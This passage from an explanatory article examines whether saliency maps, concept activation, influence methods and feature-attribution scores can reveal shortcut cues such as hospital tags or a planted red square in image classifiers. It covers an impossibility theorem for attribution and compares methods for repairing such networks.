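The team also tested two alternatives to saliency maps. In the first, concept activation, the user collects images of something, such as hospital tags. The software finds the direction in the network's internal values that separates these from other images, then measures whether moving in that direction raises a class score. This method revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but it failed for the blur. When they tested only medical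 concepts such as the wrist, the shortcut networks looked normal. The second method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It pointed to tagged training images only when someone chose a test image with a tag.

Finally, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale from 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The team told one group about possible false cues and left the other group uninformed. The median ratings were:

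| Explanation shown | Uninformed: sound network | Uninformed: shortcut network | Informed: sound network | Informed: shortcut network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that no method was effective for uninformed people, because none led them to reject the shortcut network. The maps may still have helped a little. Without an explanation, the uninformed group rated both networks 4, and with SmoothGrad maps they rated the shortcut network 3. But one-point differences in this table are weak evidence, because the informed people who saw no explanation rated the shortcut network higher than the sound one, with no obvious reason except chance.

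In the husky study, by contrast, almost all the students named the snow as a cue after seeing the maps. But the researchers had asked them how the classifier told the animals apart, and a tester who only has to decide whether to approve a network has less reason to look for one.

Some researchers are more optimistic about maps. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) also trained a network with a known false cue, and found that combining SmoothGrad with integrated gradients was the most promising way to help users spot it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal even unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation on this task.

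### What importance scores can't settle

Better methods might do better in such experiments, but there is a mathematical limit for some of the most popular ones. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied questions about small changes to an input, such as whether the output would change if a watermark became slightly brighter. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies two conditions:

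- completeness: the importance scores add up to the output for this input minus the average output over the baseline;
- linearity: if the network simply adds up separate functions of the features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_p(x_p), each feature gets the score that its own function would give it.

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both. Occlusion doesn't satisfy completeness, because it can give each of two redundant cues a score of 0. The theorem also doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

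The theorem assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the question is about. It also assumes that the family of possible networks is flexible enough to behave in any way the question allows within that range, and to be piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are usually this flexible.

Suppose an inspector uses only the importance scores to decide whether the output depends on small changes to a feature. Specificity is then the chance of clearing a network that doesn't depend on them, and sensitivity is the chance of catching one that does. Both refer to the network that is hardest to judge. The theorem states that

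specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

An inspector who tossed a coin would reach 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Let x be the brightness of a tag, with a baseline of 0. In the photograph x is 1, and the inspector wants to know what happens between 0.9 and 1.1. With only one feature, completeness fixes its score at f(1) − f(0). Four networks whose outputs follow straight lines between the values shown could behave like this:

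| Network | f(0) | f(0.9) | f(1) | f(1.1) | Importance score | Effect of a slightly brighter tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | output rises |
| C | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | output falls |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

Networks A, B and C respond differently even though they have the same score. A and D have different scores but respond identically in the range that matters. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such networks exist for any number of features and any two behaviours an inspector might want to distinguish.

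In this example, the score correctly shows what would happen if the tag were removed completely, because removing it produces the baseline. The theorem doesn't apply there, because the range of changes would include the baseline. But with several features, the score may not show even the effect of complete removal, as happened with SHAP's scores for the ruler and the ink circle when either one alone was enough.

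Because the theorem is about the hardest network to judge, it doesn't show that the scores are usually wrong. The paper therefore also looks at averages, using simple curves such as f(x) = ax² − x. Suppose the baseline values have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.6. At x = 1, the score is

f(1) − average of f = (a − 1) − 0.6a = 0.4a − 1,

which is positive only if a is above 2.5. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above 0.5. For any a between 0.5 and 2.5, the score is therefore negative even though increasing x would raise the output. If a comes from a standard normal distribution, this happens about 30% of the time.

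The team also tested whether the scores could predict the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range, using networks trained on five collections of tables and three of small images. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method performed close to chance on the images. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, and changing one pixel slightly is very different from removing a whole tag, so these results don't show that maps are useless for finding tags.

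*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims a separate limit, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

### Asking the network directly

The theorem limits what people can conclude from importance scores alone. They can still learn more by changing the feature and running the network again, because the new outputs come from the range they are asking about.

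Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs a simple test needs. It tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ and raises an alarm if the output ever changes by more than ε. If the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature, the test has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the term in brackets is 0.6. Five runs then give a sensitivity of 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. The test never gives a false alarm, because perturbing the feature doesn't change the output of a network that ignores it.

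The number of runs grows quickly with the number of features. For a watermark of ten pixels that can each change separately, the paper estimates roughly 20,000 runs. But an inspector needs only one extra run per photograph to find out whether removing the whole watermark changes the output. The spurious score works similarly, by adding a cue and running the network again.

These tests can only detect a shortcut that someone thinks to check for. An inspector who has never noticed the hospital tag, for example, won't test whether removing it changes the network's output.

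### A red patch that isn't in the photograph

Training images can reveal a cue that the test image lacks. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep. The test images had no square, and the network often labelled sheep as cows.

For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep. The image had no red square to highlight, just as LIME could not mark the missing snow in a photograph of a husky. A viewer might have concluded that the network misclassified the sheep as a cow because of how the sheep looked, when the error came from the missing red square.

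Bacha and George instead searched for the training images that had most influenced the prediction. For each image, they calculated how the network's error would change with each of its weights. This gives one list of numbers, g_train, for a training image and another, g_test, for the test image. They compared the two lists by their cosine similarity:

S = (g_train · g_test) / (‖g_train‖ × ‖g_test‖).

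A small training step on the training image should reduce the error on the test image if S is positive and increase it if S is negative. For example, the lists (1, 2) and (2, 1) give S = 4/5 = 0.8, so training on one image should reduce the error on the other.

They then calculated how S would change with each pixel of the training image, which produced a saliency map of that image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the map highlighted the square.

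They also tested whether such maps mark pixels that matter, using 1,000 pairs of training and test images from CIFAR-10. They kept the top 20% of the pixels in each training image, filled in the rest with the average colour and trained the network for one step on the result. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, it rose by 0.083. The top pixels also did significantly better than random ones at the other levels tested, from 10% to 60%.

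The evidence that the method finds shortcuts is weaker. The red square comes from one printed example. In a larger test, the researchers added a coloured patch to between 0% and 100% of the training images of dogs, then to test images of ships. As the share of dogs with patches rose, the network mistook more of the ships for dogs, and the maps of the most harmful training images highlighted the patch more. But these test images contained the patch, so an ordinary map could have highlighted it too. The highlighting could also have increased because more of the training images contained a patch to highlight. Adding the patch equally often to every class would show whether the maps still highlight it when it doesn't predict the class.

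### Repairing the network

Once someone has identified a shortcut, the next task is to stop the network from using it. Importance scores can help with this. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, use them to decide which layer of a network to edit. Their method compares an image x̃ that contains the cue with a cleaned copy x. It applies integrated gradients to each layer, with x̃ as the baseline, so the scores in every layer add up to

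f(x) − f(x̃).

The total is the same for every layer, so the layers can be compared. The software combines these scores with the direction of the planned edit and changes the layer where the edit should help most. The team reports good results with as few as one cleaned image, but someone has to know the cue to make that image.

Delzer and Bender, whose study also tested the sorting method SpRAy, compared five ways of correcting a network. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, using a small set of images in which the cue no longer predicts the class. Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, divides the images into groups, such as sheep with and without a red square, and minimises the error of the group that does worst:

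minimise over all weights: max_g (average error in group g).

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both find the direction in the network's internal values that represents the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC trains the network to respond to it less. The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), generates images altered to change the network's answer and adds them to the training data to break the link between the cue and the class.

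CFKD improved the networks most consistently, and it and the two ClArC methods generally did better than Deep Feature Reweighting and Group DRO. Delzer and Bender call these three methods explanation-based, but the methods repair the network using altered images or directions in its internal activations, so their success is not evidence that saliency maps reveal shortcuts. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so a comparison by an outside team would be valuable.

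CFKD has a practical advantage because, unlike the other four methods, it doesn't require labels showing which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tested the other four with both correct labels and SpRAy's less reliable ones.

A shortage of images that break the pattern also makes it hard to choose a correction method's settings. Suppose only two of the sheep images set aside for this lack the red square. If the network gets one of them right, its accuracy on such images is 50%, and one lucky guess would raise it to 100%. A developer could then choose the wrong settings even if the method works.
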